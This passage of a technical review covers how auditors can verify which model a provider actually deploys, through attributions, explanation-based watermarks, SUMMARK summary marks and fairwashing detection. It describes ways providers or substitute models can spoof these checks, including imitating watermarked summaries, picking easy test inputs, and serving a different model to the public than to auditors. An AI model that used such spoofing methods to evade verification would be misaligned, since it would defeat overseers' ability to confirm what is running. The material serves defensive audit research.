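Integrated Gradients gave mixed results when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3. After several blocks had been randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance was still similar to the original. When they kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline persists because the method multiplies gradients by the input, so a black background pixel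 scores zero whatever the weights are. An auditor who uses this method should compare the signed scores, since the pictures can look alike for very different models.

Later work partly confirmed these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomizing the model's weights changed the output of every tested method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer type of image model and also found large changes in the maps.

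*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the verdict on Guided Backpropagation. The method passed a modified version of the test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. This suggests that the choice of images matters as well as the method. If a picture contains only a bird, almost any map will highlight the bird. An auditor checking a model's identity therefore needs inputs on which the claimed model and the likely substitutes would rely on different features.

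Passing the test also doesn't show that an attribution can detect the changes providers are likely to make. A network with random weights is about as different from the original as a network of the same design can be, and few providers would serve one. An attribution that changes completely when the weights are randomized can still barely change when a provider quantizes the model to 8 bits.

### Attributions before and after an update

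Real updates are a closer match to the auditor's problem. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, compared pairs of model versions in 45 settings: five types of classifier, three small datasets and three pairs for each combination. To compute an attribution, they replaced one feature at a time with a typical value from the training data and recorded how far the score fell. They then subtracted the old version's attributions from the new version's:

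Δφ(x) = φ_B(x) − φ_A(x)

Both versions received the same inputs and replacement values, and the researchers explained the same class for each, so only the model differed.

Substantial changes to a model generally produced large differences in attribution. In one pair of random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, one model limited tree depth to 5 and the other had no limit. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, their absolute differences in attribution added up to 78.55 per case on average and had a correlation of 0.94 with the change in output. For logistic regression, a much simpler model, the average across all pairs was 4.24. The correlation with the change in output was sometimes weak, as when doubling the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour classifier for handwritten digits gave a difference of 65.81 but a correlation of only 0.28.

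In five pairs, the two versions had the same ten most important features, and Hemmat and Fatemi describe such updates as cosmetic. These updates probably changed the settings without changing the resulting classifier. Three changed only how a nearest-neighbour classifier searches for neighbours, which should not affect which neighbours it finds. A fourth changed the rule for how many features a random forest considers at each split, but both rules round down to three for the wine dataset's 13 features. The perfect agreement therefore shows that this attribution method adds no noise of its own, but it is little evidence of whether the method can detect a slight change in a model.

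The choice of measure also affects how strong a match is as evidence. For example, any two lists of ten features drawn from the same 13 must share at least seven.

Hemmat and Fatemi suggest rules of thumb for deciding whether an update is safe to deploy, such as an overlap above 0.9 between the top-ten lists, and say that these are not universal. An auditor instead needs to know which version is running, and even a harmless update produces a new version.

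### Changes in the data and in the explainer

Attributions can also change when the model has not. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained a fraud detector on the earliest 60% of a set of card transactions and applied it, unchanged, to four later periods of 59,054 transactions each. The detector was an isolation forest, which flags transactions that random splits of the data quickly separate from the rest. Ozechi derived the explanations from the paths that each transaction took through the trees.

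Ozechi tested explanations by replacing the five highest-ranked features with typical values and measuring how much the detector's score changed. The average change fell by a relative 9.1%, from 3.49% in the first period to 3.17% in the last. Feature rankings also shifted somewhat, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring periods. The detector was the same throughout, so an auditor who took these changes as a sign of a new model would have raised a false alarm.

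Ozechi then retrained the detector on newer data and tested the original detector's explanations on the new version. The old explanations' top features produced 72% to 77% of the score change that the new detector's own explanations did, and about 14 to 16 times as much as randomly chosen features. Much of an explanation can still apply after retraining, which would make it harder to tell the new version from the old one by its top features. The study covers one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method. It measured how well explanations fit a model but didn't test whether they could identify it.

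A simple example from Mougan and colleagues shows how the data alone can have this effect. A fixed model adds two features. At first, one ranges from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2, and then they swap ranges. The predictions keep the same distribution, but the average SHAP value of one feature rises from 0 to 1, and that of the other falls from 0 to −1. In an experiment with a fixed tree-based model, the researchers introduced a correlation of 0.2 between two previously independent features. Tests on each feature separately found no significant change in 50,000 samples, but the SHAP values changed significantly (p below 10⁻¹⁴⁰). This sensitivity is useful for monitoring data, but it would cause false alarms for an auditor who compared attributions from this month's customers with those from last month's.

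If the auditor explained the claimed model A on inputs x, and the service now runs model B on inputs x′, the observed difference has three parts:

φ_B(x′) − φ_A(x) + noise = [φ_B(x′) − φ_A(x′)] + [φ_A(x′) − φ_A(x)] + noise

The first bracket is about the model, and the second, which is about the data, disappears if the auditor uses the same inputs each time. With SHAP, she also has to keep the background data the same. For example, the model 2a + b at (1, 1) has SHAP values of (2, 1) when both features average zero in the background data, but (1, 1) when a averages 0.5 and b still averages zero.

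Noise in feature attributions comes from random choices within the explanation method and, for language models, from sampling in the service itself. LIME's coefficients, for example, depend on which altered copies of the input it draws. The curve a² has a slope of 2 at a = 1, but a straight line through its points at a = 0 and a = 1 has a slope of 1, and a line through those at a = 1 and a = 2 has a slope of 3. Using the same altered copies for the service and the reference removes this source of variation. To estimate the remaining variation, the auditor can run the explanation on the reference copy many times and measure how much the results differ.

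Reducing the noise too much can remove the differences that help identify a model. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (2019) examined a version of LIME that uses ridge regression, which stabilises coefficients by penalising large ones. When the altered copies were very close to the original input, the penalty dominated and the fitted line became flat. Every model would then get coefficients near zero, so any substitute would appear to match the expected model.

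### Error rates for attribution tests

No published study appears to measure both the false alarm rate and the detection rate of feature attributions as a test of claims about which model is running, so the likelihood ratio of a match is unknown.

Most related work is about stolen models and tests whether one model was derived from another. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Zest of LIME*, run LIME on a set of reference inputs, join each model's coefficients into one list, and measure the angle between the lists. This works even for models with different architectures. But the angle ignores scale, so two models with scores 2a + b and 4a + 2b would be at distance zero, although their scores for the same input can fall on opposite sides of a fixed approval threshold. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023), a survey, notes that the performance of fingerprinting methods is sensitive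 to the threshold that separates a match from a mismatch. Other proposals use relevance scores traced back through the network (*InFIP*, 2022) or attributions steered towards a chosen pattern (*FIT-Print*, 2025).

The closest measurements for language models come from Shao and colleagues, who estimate a kind of gradient from text alone. They take two code-completion prompts and make four variants of each by swapping words for similar ones. They send each of the ten prompts to the model 20 times, convert the texts into vectors, and average the vectors for each prompt's answers. They then use a regression to estimate how changes in the prompt alter the answer, and the resulting table of numbers is the model's fingerprint. The chance that a related pair of models scored higher than an unrelated pair was 72.0% with 20 answers per prompt and 60.7% with one.

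The benchmark contained 149 models derived from seven base models. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs counted as matches, the method recognised 36.6% of related pairs. If genuine copies of a claimed model matched at that rate, a match would have a likelihood ratio of about 37 in favour of the claimed model over an unrelated substitute. A mismatch would have a ratio of 0.64, which is only weak evidence against the provider. Exact copies may well match more often than the fine-tuned and merged relatives in this benchmark, but the study does not report a rate for them. The study counts those relatives as correct matches, so its figures cannot show whether the method would detect a provider serving an altered version of the claimed model.

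The gain over comparing answers alone was small. On the same benchmark and with the same 200-query limit, Shao and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' equality test, which uses no attributions, recognised 32.9% of related pairs.

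## Marks planted in explanations and reasoning summaries

The attributions described so far arise naturally, so an auditor must test substitute models to learn how often they match. A watermark is a pattern that someone deliberately plants in a model or its outputs to detect later. If the pattern is random and secret, a model trained by someone else can match it only by chance, and the auditor can calculate the probability of a match. That probability is the denominator of the likelihood ratio for every unrelated substitute, including models the auditor has never seen.

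This advantage requires the developer to plant the mark, or let an auditor plant it, before the service launches. Someone also has to record the pattern in advance. Otherwise, anyone could send arbitrary inputs to a finished model and present its answers as a pattern they had planted. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) describes how the owner can register a timestamped hash of the secret key before deployment, which fixes the pattern without revealing it.

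### Explanation as a Watermark

Many watermarks for image classifiers are backdoors. The developer trains the model to mislabel a few secret trigger images, and later checks whether a suspect model makes the same mistakes. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation as a Watermark*, object that other people can exploit a backdoor. They also object that every classifier mislabels some images, so someone falsely claiming to own a model can easily find a few to use as evidence. Their method hides the mark in the model's feature attributions instead, without changing its answers.

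The owner first chooses a trigger input, which keeps its correct label, and a secret string W of k signs, each +1 or −1. In the main image experiments, the string encoded a small picture of the letters "AI", with one sign per pixel.

To read a string out of a model, the owner uses a variant of LIME that hides some of the trigger's k parts in each altered copy. A ridge regression turns v, the model's probabilities for the correct label on those copies, into a score for each part:

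E = (MᵀM + λI)⁻¹Mᵀv

M is a table of ones and zeros showing which parts each copy kept, and λ controls the penalty on large scores. The signs of the scores in E form the string.

An ordinary model would produce an arbitrary string, so the owner trains the model further until the signs match W. The training minimises the usual loss plus a multiple of a second term:

Σ max(0, ε − Eᵢ·Wᵢ)

A part adds nothing to this sum once its score has the right sign and a size of at least ε. For example, suppose W begins +, −, + and the first three scores are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. With ε = 0.01, the first and third parts add nothing. The second adds 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21, so training pushes its score below zero.

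To test a suspect model, the owner uses the same trigger to read the model's string, then compares it with W using a chi-squared test, which tests whether two sets of signs are associated. A p-value below 0.01 counts as a match. A string that is wrong in every position also produces a low p-value, so an auditor should check that more than half of the signs agree.

Shao and colleagues recovered 64-bit marks perfectly from both the image classifier ResNet-18 and the 2019 language model GPT-2. At worst, a 64-bit mark lowered the classifier's accuracy on a 100-class set of photographs from 76.4% to 75.8%, and a 1,024-bit mark lowered it to 72.8%. A 64-bit mark harmed GPT-2's performance more, raising its perplexity on one dataset from 43.3 to 48.6 (higher perplexity means the model predicts text less well).

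The method works best when the service returns probabilities. When the researchers had only labels and used 256 masked copies for both training and reading, they recovered 56.6% of a 256-bit string, not much better than guessing. With 4,096 copies, they recovered 94.5%. *StealthMark* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to models that outline organs and tumours in medical scans, so that a LIME map of a trigger image shows a QR code. The check fails if the service returns only the final outline, without the probabilities.

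### The chance of a lucky match

If each of 64 signs is independently right half the time, the chance that all of them match is

(1/2)⁶⁴ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰

or about 1 in 18 quintillion. (The chi-squared test, an approximation, gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹³ for a perfect match.) A practical test has to tolerate some errors, because later training can flip signs. If the auditor accepts up to 10 wrong signs, the chance becomes

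Σ C(64, d) / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁸, summed over d = 0 to 10

where C(64, d) is the number of ways to choose which d signs are wrong. That is still only 1 in 100 million.

Multiplying together a probability of one half for each sign is valid only if the signs are independent. Neighbouring parts of a picture often belong to the same object, so their attributions may share a sign. Suppose an unmarked model's 64 signs always come in 8 blocks of 8, and the secret string is a logo made of the same blocks. Then only 8 block signs have to match by chance, and the probability of a perfect match is 1 in 256.

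The owner can avoid this problem by generating the string with coin flips. Each of the model's signs then has an independent 50% chance of agreeing with the string, no matter how strongly the signs are linked to each other, as long as nobody chose the string or the trigger to suit that model.

The experiments fit this explanation. When Shao and colleagues read 1,024-bit strings from unmarked image classifiers, between 43.0% and 53.7% of the signs matched the "AI" picture. If the signs were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the standard deviation would be about 1.6 percentage points, yet 3 of the 12 results were more than 3.5 standard deviations below 50%. For unmarked GPT-2 models, they used random strings for the comparison, and all 20 results were within two standard deviations of 50%. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the choice of string may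 not be the only cause.

None of the 56 comparisons with unmarked models counted as a match, although the lowest p-value, 0.012, was close to the threshold. Those comparisons are far too few to confirm a false-match rate of 1 in 100 million, so confidence in that rate has to come from how the owner chose the string.

### FIT-Print and false ownership claims

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) showed that a dishonest owner can choose evidence that also matches other people's models and register it in advance. A timestamp does not prevent this, because the false evidence is older than the models it is used against.

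*FIT-Print* found the same weakness in fingerprints that compare two models' outputs on chosen inputs. These methods treat similar outputs as a sign of shared origin, which fails when the inputs are so easy that almost every model responds the same way. With such inputs, one method's average distance between unrelated models fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for real copies.

The risk in an identity audit comes from the provider, who wants the audit to find a match. If the provider supplies the test inputs, it can choose ones for which the claimed model and a cheaper substitute give matching results. The auditor should therefore choose the inputs.

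*FIT-Print* makes false claims harder by fixing the expected result in advance. The owner picks a target, such as a 256-bit picture of a file and a pen, and adjusts the test inputs until the model's attributions reproduce it. The model doesn't change. The owner then registers the model, the inputs and the target with a trusted third party.

The LIME version starts with an ordinary photograph and divides it into 256 rectangles. For many copies with random rectangles blacked out, it records the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many labels and low when it favours one. Using entropy means that the method does not need to know the correct label. Least squares then estimates each rectangle's effect:

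v = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀp

A records which rectangles each copy kept, and p holds the entropies. An optimiser makes small changes to the photograph until the signs of v match the target. It does this for several altered versions of the model at once, such as fine-tuned and pruned ones (pruning deletes weights or neurons), so that the target also appears in models derived from it.

A suspect model counts as a copy if at most 80 of its 256 signs are wrong. If an unrelated model's signs were independent coin flips, it would pass this test less than once in a billion tries. In the experiments, the method recognised all 48 copies and altered versions of four image classifiers, including models that had been fine-tuned, pruned, retrained for a different task, or trained to imitate the original's outputs. It matched none of the 144 unrelated pairs.

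The one-in-a-billion figure does not hold in every setting. When the researchers used only the model's top label instead of its probabilities, unrelated models got an average of 39.9% of the signs wrong, or about 102 out of 256. Coin flips would give 128 errors, with a standard deviation of 8. No unrelated model passed in this setting either, but the coin-flip calculation no longer gives an upper limit on how often one would. *FIT-Print* also acknowledges that it has no formal proof of resistance to false claims and that no suitable registry exists yet.

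Because the mark is in the test inputs, an auditor who has the weights can prepare the test after launch. She doesn't need the provider's help if the model is open-weight, but the developer of a closed model would have to share the weights with her.

### SUMMARK

Both methods above were designed to settle who owns a model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses which model is deployed. Its system, SUMMARK, plants a mark in reasoning summaries, which services such as OpenAI's and Google's show users in place of the full reasoning. The mark affects only the wording of the summary, so it does not constrain the answer.

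Before deployment, a trusted auditor enrols each model that the provider may claim to be running. She uses a secret key to give each model its own set of tokens, about 30% of the vocabulary, and limits the overlap between sets. For each model, she then trains an adapter, a small number of extra weights that make the model more likely to use tokens from its set. The original weights stay fixed, and the provider turns the adapter on only to write the summary.

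To check a summary s of T tokens, the auditor counts how many belong to the claimed model's set. She compares this count, C, with the counts in genuine summaries of the same length, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Z = (C − μ)/σ

The auditor rejects the claim if Z falls below a threshold that 99% of genuine summaries exceed. For example, suppose genuine 200-token summaries contain 120 of the secret tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A summary with 70 would have a Z of (70 − 120)/8 = −6.25, so the auditor would reject the claim.

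Zhang and colleagues tested seven substitutions among four small open-weight models, three Qwen and one Llama. They compared SUMMARK with T5, a language model they trained to recognise the source of unmarked summaries. The table gives the share of substituted summaries each method detected at a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Subject of the summary | SUMMARK, average | SUMMARK, hardest pair | T5, average | T5, hardest pair |
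|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99.9% | 99.6% | 86.8% | 63.6% |
| General questions | 97.5% | 87.4% | 52.1% | 0% |
| Programming | 100% | 100% | 74.9% | 10.5% |

These rates are for single summaries. On general questions, one pass has a likelihood ratio of about 40 (0.99/0.025) against an average substitute and about 8 against the hardest one. The auditor judges each summary separately, so mixed routing doesn't weaken the evidence from each summary, but she has to sample enough requests to reach the substitute.

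Much of SUMMARK's advantage over T5 comes from the planted words. T5 detected 89.4% of substitutions on mathematics when each model had an adapter trained on ordinary, unmarked summaries, while SUMMARK detected 99.8% with the same amount of training data. A single secret word list shared by all the models was almost useless, because it could show that a summary was marked but not which model wrote it. SUMMARK also detected at least 99% of substitutions by models that the researchers had left out when training the adapters to be distinguishable, which supports the idea that a secret mark can expose substitutes the auditor did not anticipate.

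SUMMARK performed worse with more enrolled models. Its average detection on mathematics fell from 99.9% with four models to 74.6% with eight, and was 81.9% with twelve. With six models, T5 did slightly better than SUMMARK.

The false alarm rate also depends on the subject. With thresholds set on mathematics, the rate averaged 0.6% on programming and 1.2% on general questions, and reached 2.5% in one general-question test. An auditor who checks thousands of summaries would need to measure the rate on the kind of requests she plans to send.

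### Rewriting, quantization and spoofing

Shuffling sentences, deleting words at random or cutting a summary short barely affected SUMMARK, because a count of tokens does not depend on their order. Detection stayed at or above 99.5% for every pair. Bilingual rewriting, which replaces many of the words, reduced detection to 79.0% on average and 57.4% for the hardest pair. An honest service that translated or polished its summaries before showing them would also remove some of the secret tokens, and an auditor using the original threshold might reject the service.

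SUMMARK defines a model's identity by its family and size, so a quantized version still counts as the same model. With the standard training, the test flagged between 0% and 1.8% of summaries from 8-bit and 4-bit versions, about the same as the 1% false alarm rate. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the auditor cannot use it to determine whether the provider has quantized the model.

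The auditor can change this by adding a term to the adapter's training that weakens the mark when the model runs at lower precision. With this term, the test flagged at least 91.6% of summaries from quantized versions of three of the four models. For the smallest model, Qwen-1.5B, it still flagged only 3.6% of the 8-bit version's summaries on programming and 11.3% on mathematics.

The defence against spoofing fails if someone who sees only the summaries can reproduce the pattern of secret tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of substitute. Those that tried to infer the secret tokens passed 4.2% of the time on average and 21.6% at worst. Those trained to imitate genuine summaries passed less than 5% of the time for four of the seven model pairs, but a Qwen model imitating Llama passed 62.9% of the time. A pass is only about 1.6 times as likely from the genuine model as from that imitation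 (a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.629).

The researchers also assume that the provider can use the adapter but cannot copy it or learn the key. They suggest running the adapter on the auditor's server or inside a protected wrapper, but built neither. If the auditor's server ran both the claimed model and the adapter, a match would show that the server had written the summary, but would provide little evidence about which model was on the provider's machines.

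### Proof of ownership and proof of deployment

An ownership mark has to survive changes to the model, because a thief could otherwise remove it with a little extra training. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, more than 85% of the signs matched throughout 20 rounds of fine-tuning, and more than 90% matched after pruning. When they tried to overwrite the mark with a new one, the classifier's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 69.2%, but 89.9% of the original signs still matched.

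This durability is a weakness for an auditor checking whether a service still runs the model she tested. A provider could fine-tune the claimed model until it answered dangerous requests, and the mark would probably survive. Both the original and the altered model would then pass, so the likelihood ratio between them would be close to 1. A match with either ownership method supports the claim that the deployed model descends from the marked one, but not that it is the audited version.

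Giving each version its own mark would not fully solve the problem, because a later version trained from an earlier one could still pass the earlier version's test. After the overwriting test, the classifier carried both marks, with 81.5% of the new signs matching.

A mark could instead be designed to break when the model changes. Shao and colleagues found that the margin ε controls how durable the mark is. After they pruned 40% of the network, 98.0% of the signs matched with ε = 0.01, but only 62.0% matched with ε = 0.0001, down from 96.9% before pruning. They chose the larger value to protect ownership, but an auditor looking for alterations might prefer the smaller one. Shao and colleagues did not test whether a fragile mark could detect light fine-tuning without also rejecting honest services.

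*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) makes a similar distinction for watermarks in text. A robust watermark remains detectable after someone changes a few words of a model's output to make it offensive, so it cannot prove that the model wrote the passage as it stands. The paper therefore proposes a second detector that is deliberately not robust to edits.

SUMMARK comes closer to proof of deployment, because it tests the summary that the service returns for an ordinary request and can be trained to react to quantization. But it doesn't test the answer. A provider could have a cheaper model write the answer and use the claimed model, with its adapter, only for the few sentences of summary. Every summary would pass, even though the claimed model had written none of the answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe a match as evidence that the summary is consistent with the claimed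 model, and say that extending it to the answer would require either attestation or a mechanism that ties the summary to the answer.

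## Whether an explanation comes from the deployed model

Feature attributions have the same weakness as SUMMARK's summaries: the decision and its explanation are separate outputs, and nothing in either ties them together. To reason from an explanation to the deployed model, an auditor needs four premises:

1. The provider returned this explanation for this request.
2. The provider computed it from a certain model, M.
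3. M also made the decision.
4. M serves ordinary users.

Suppose a bank's service rejects a loan application and reports that low income took 3 points off the applicant's score and existing debt took off 2. An auditor can establish that the service returned these numbers by recording the response, but not that they came from the claimed model. The bank could have computed them from another model that gives the same values for this applicant, or an employee could have typed them in. Even if the claimed model produced the explanation, a substitute may have made the decision. And if the claimed model did both, the bank may be using it only for the auditor's requests. The explanation is the same in every case, so its content doesn't help the auditor distinguish between them (the likelihood ratio is 1).

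If the bank's explanation differs from the one computed on the reference copy by more than the method's usual noise, the bank did not compute its explanation from the claimed model in the way it said.

### Fairwashing

Fairwashing means presenting a fair-looking explanation for an unfair model. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced the term in work on discrimination. The problem also matters for identifying the deployed model, because the explanation describes one model while another makes the decisions.

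Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured how closely such explanations can follow a model's decisions. Their explanations were themselves simple models, such as logistic regressions, which people can read more easily than a neural network. Fidelity is the share of people for whom the explanation e and the complex model b give the same decision:

fidelity(e) = (1/|X|) Σ 1[e(x) = b(x)]

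The sum runs over the group X whose decisions e explains, and each term is 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. For every model type and fairness measure they report, the researchers found a logistic regression that was less than half as unfair as the model it explained and still had high fidelity.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Whether a US adult earns over $50,000 | above 92% |
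| Marketing | Whether a bank customer will open a term deposit | above 96% |
| COMPAS | Whether an offender in Florida will reoffend within two years | above 81% |
| Default Credit | Whether a Taiwanese credit card user will default | above 90% |

High fidelity is easier to reach when one decision is much more common than the other. If a model rejects 90% of applicants, an explanation that rejects everybody has 90% fidelity and treats all groups alike. However, the fairwashed explanations were almost as faithful as ones the researchers built without a fairness requirement, and they matched the model's decisions about as well for new people as for the people they were built for.

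Aïvodji and colleagues then tested whether an explanation made for one model would fit others. On Adult Income, an explanation built for a neural network agreed with 95% of the network's decisions, 94% of an AdaBoost model's, 95% of a random forest's and 93% of an XGBoost model's. In some other combinations, the explanation did not transfer.

An explanation that fits the decisions this well is therefore very weak evidence of which of the four models made them. An auditor would need about 1,500 decisions to tell 95% agreement from 93% with a 5% chance of error in each direction. Even that many would not distinguish the neural network from the random forest, which had the same fidelity to the nearest percent. The explanation fits several models because the models largely agree. The neural network and AdaBoost disagree with the explanation on only 5% and 6% of decisions, so they must agree with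 each other on at least 89%.

Researchers have also made LIME and SHAP produce explanations of a harmless-looking model while a discriminatory model made the decisions, according to Popoola and Sheppard's (2026) survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

### What one user can check

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of her skin colour but blames her white shoes. She can confirm that her shoes are white and that he refused her, but not that he refuses everyone in white shoes, which is what his explanation implies.

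A user with a single explanation provably cannot detect whether it hides the use of forbidden features. For any applicant and any decision, some rule that uses only permitted features gives the same decision, and the explanation could be a truthful account of that rule. Half of all possible yes-or-no rules on the permitted features give that decision, since every rule that rejects this applicant has an opposite that accepts her.

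Users can learn more by comparing the decisions and explanations they receive. If one guest is turned away for wearing white shoes and another guest in white shoes gets in, the shoes cannot have been the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they have the same permitted features but receive different decisions. A service that secretly uses a forbidden feature always has at least one such pair, because otherwise its decisions would depend on the permitted features alone.

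In an identity audit, a contradiction like this shows that no single, unchanging model made both decisions in the way the explanations describe. The provider may have updated the model between the two requests, or the service may choose its answers partly at random, so the contradiction doesn't prove deception.

Contradictions can also be rare. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on records of German bank customers and treated four of the 24 features (employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner) as forbidden. Replacing all four in one customer's record with another customer's values changed the decision 4.25% of the time. Replacing only sex and marital status changed it 0.27% of the time. They estimate that a user would need to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction. Calculating from the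 average rates gives about 107 and 1,700, but the rates varied between networks. Two real customers seldom match on all 20 other features, so users would have to invent profiles to create these pairs. A provider can block such tests by limiting the number of requests.

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how much data such comparisons need when each explanation applies only near one input. They treat an explanation as a region around the applicant plus a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions inside it. Applicants can pool their results and test each rule on others who fall inside its region. In the worst case, the number of people needed grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. If each region covers one applicant in a million and 10,000 applicants pool their results, about 99%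 of the explanations will have nobody else to test them on.

The regions shrink quickly as the number of features d grows. In one example that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed, a linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 features, that share is less than one person in a billion. They conclude that users who see only decisions and explanations often cannot verify the explanations, and that a third-party auditor needs more access to the model. Their framework covers LIME and gradients but not SHAP.

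### Auditing with prior knowledge

All these checks compare the provider's outputs with one another. If every answer and explanation comes from the same substitute model, the outputs will be consistent and the auditor cannot detect the switch, as Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri point out in *XAudit* (2022). To detect it, she needs to compare the outputs with something the provider did not supply.

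Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, studied an auditor who already knows roughly what an honest provider's answers should look like. In their scenario, the provider uses one model for the public and gives the auditor altered answers that make it look fair. The auditor has a dataset D of cases with known correct answers, and she considers a model h believable if it belongs to the set

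H = {h : L(h, D) < τ}

L measures how many errors h makes on D, and τ is the limit the auditor sets for an honest provider. She flags answers as manipulated when L exceeds τ. D must stay private, because a provider that knows which answers she would believe can always choose some that are both believable and fair, if any exist.

Suppose the auditor asks about 1,000 people, half from each of two groups, and the provider's model approves one group 10 percentage points more often. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give a lower bound on the number of answers m that a provider must change to pass:

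m ≥ (|d| − ε) n_min

Here d is the true gap, ε is the gap the auditor tolerates, and n_min is the size of the smaller group. If she tolerates no gap, the provider must change at least 0.10 × 500 = 50 answers. Suppose its model makes 120 errors before any changes and the auditor's limit is 150. If all 50 changes turn correct answers into wrong ones, the total rises to 170 and she detects the manipulation. If 25 of the changes correct existing errors and the other 25 introduce new ones, the total stays at 120 and she detects nothing.

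Detection therefore depends on the correct answers. If the correct answers already treat both groups alike, removing an imbalance moves the provider's answers closer to them, and the change goes undetected. If the correct answers are about as far from equal treatment as the error limit allows, detection is almost certain. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove this assuming that an honest model always stays within the limit and that all models within it are equally likely. The first assumption rules out false alarms, so the proof gives no estimate of how often they would occur in practice.

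The experiments used census data from Minnesota to predict employment, and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to predict attributes such as whether the person is smiling. The researchers took the error limit from the most accurate model they could train. The provider could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. As the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 cases, the amount the provider could hide fell to zero in only one of the four settings, predicting smiling. This is an easy task on which honest models make similar numbers of errors and the limit can be tight.

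This kind of prior knowledge is weak evidence of which model is deployed, because any accurate substitute also gives believable answers. A reference copy of the claimed model allows a much narrower test, since it predicts that model's particular answers, including its mistakes. But neither helps if the auditor gets the claimed model and everyone else gets a different one.

### Explanations that the auditor computes

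An auditor who doesn't trust the provider's explanations can run LIME or SHAP herself on the service's answers. As long as one model answers all her queries, she knows her explanation describes the model that made those decisions. This establishes the second and third premises, but it doesn't show which model it is or whether the public uses it. If she has the weights, she knows which model she is explaining, but she still has to check that it made the decision, for instance by running it on the same input and comparing the results.

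She can also test a provider's explanations, provided that its decisions are honest. *XAudit* describes a test for anchors, which are explanations that give a range of inputs where the model nearly always makes the same decision. Suppose the bank states that it rejects 95% of applicants with incomes below $20,000 and debts above $10,000. The auditor submits n random applicants from that range and measures the rejection rate. The chance that her estimate is off by Δ or more is at most

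2 exp(−2Δ²n)

With 185 applicants, the measured rate has less than a 5% chance of being off by 10 percentage points or more. A measured rate of 60% would therefore show that the explanation doesn't describe the model making the decisions. Yadav and colleagues studied how an auditor can check whether a model uses a particular feature, such as gender. They conclude that if the provider is likely to lie, testing for this directly takes fewer queries than verifying the explanations first.

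They also suggest that the provider could hand its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries. This would tie the decisions and explanations to the deposited model, but the provider could still run a different one for the public.

Access to a model's internals can help an auditor when more queries do not. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors to judge whether a developer had reported a small classifier's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Detectors that saw only the classifier's predictions did no better than chance, however much data or computing power the auditor had. Access to the classifier's hidden layers improved detection, and the early layers helped most.

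### Answers collected from ordinary users

To find out whether M serves ordinary users, the auditor has to look at what those users receive. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proposes that she send queries through the official audit interface and compare the answers with those from the public interface.

The two sources may record different information. For example, a recruiter's audit interface might ask for each candidate's gender while its public form asks only for a CV. In the researchers' data, a rule that guesses gender from the first name was right 94.2% of the time, so about 6% of comparisons would fail even with an honest provider. The auditor rejects the provider only if there are more mismatches than 95% of honest audits would produce. She has to estimate the mismatch rate for an honest provider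 from outside sources, because a provider that supplied the figure could set it high enough to hide a model substitution.

The researchers simulated a provider whose public model favoured men and whose audit interface altered enough women's results to pass a fairness test. With a budget of 750 queries, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time when she used 127 cross-checks and every time when she used about 340. If the false alarm rate is 5%, an honest provider is about three times as likely to pass 127 cross-checks as the manipulative one (0.95/0.30).

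Such discrepancies occur in practice. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite researchers who found significant differences between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European elections. A discrepancy alone does not show whether a fault or a deliberate choice caused it.

The comparison fails if the provider can recognise the auditor on the public side as well. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches, and deleted the advertisements they returned.

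Their own protocol hides which questions matter. The provider answers a large set of questions, and a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval lets the auditor read only the answers she wants without revealing which ones they are. To hide unfairness, the provider then has to falsify many more answers. Among her n chosen questions, the auditor includes k whose answers she already knows, for example from the public interface. If the provider changed m of the n answers, the chance that she catches at least one change is

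1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

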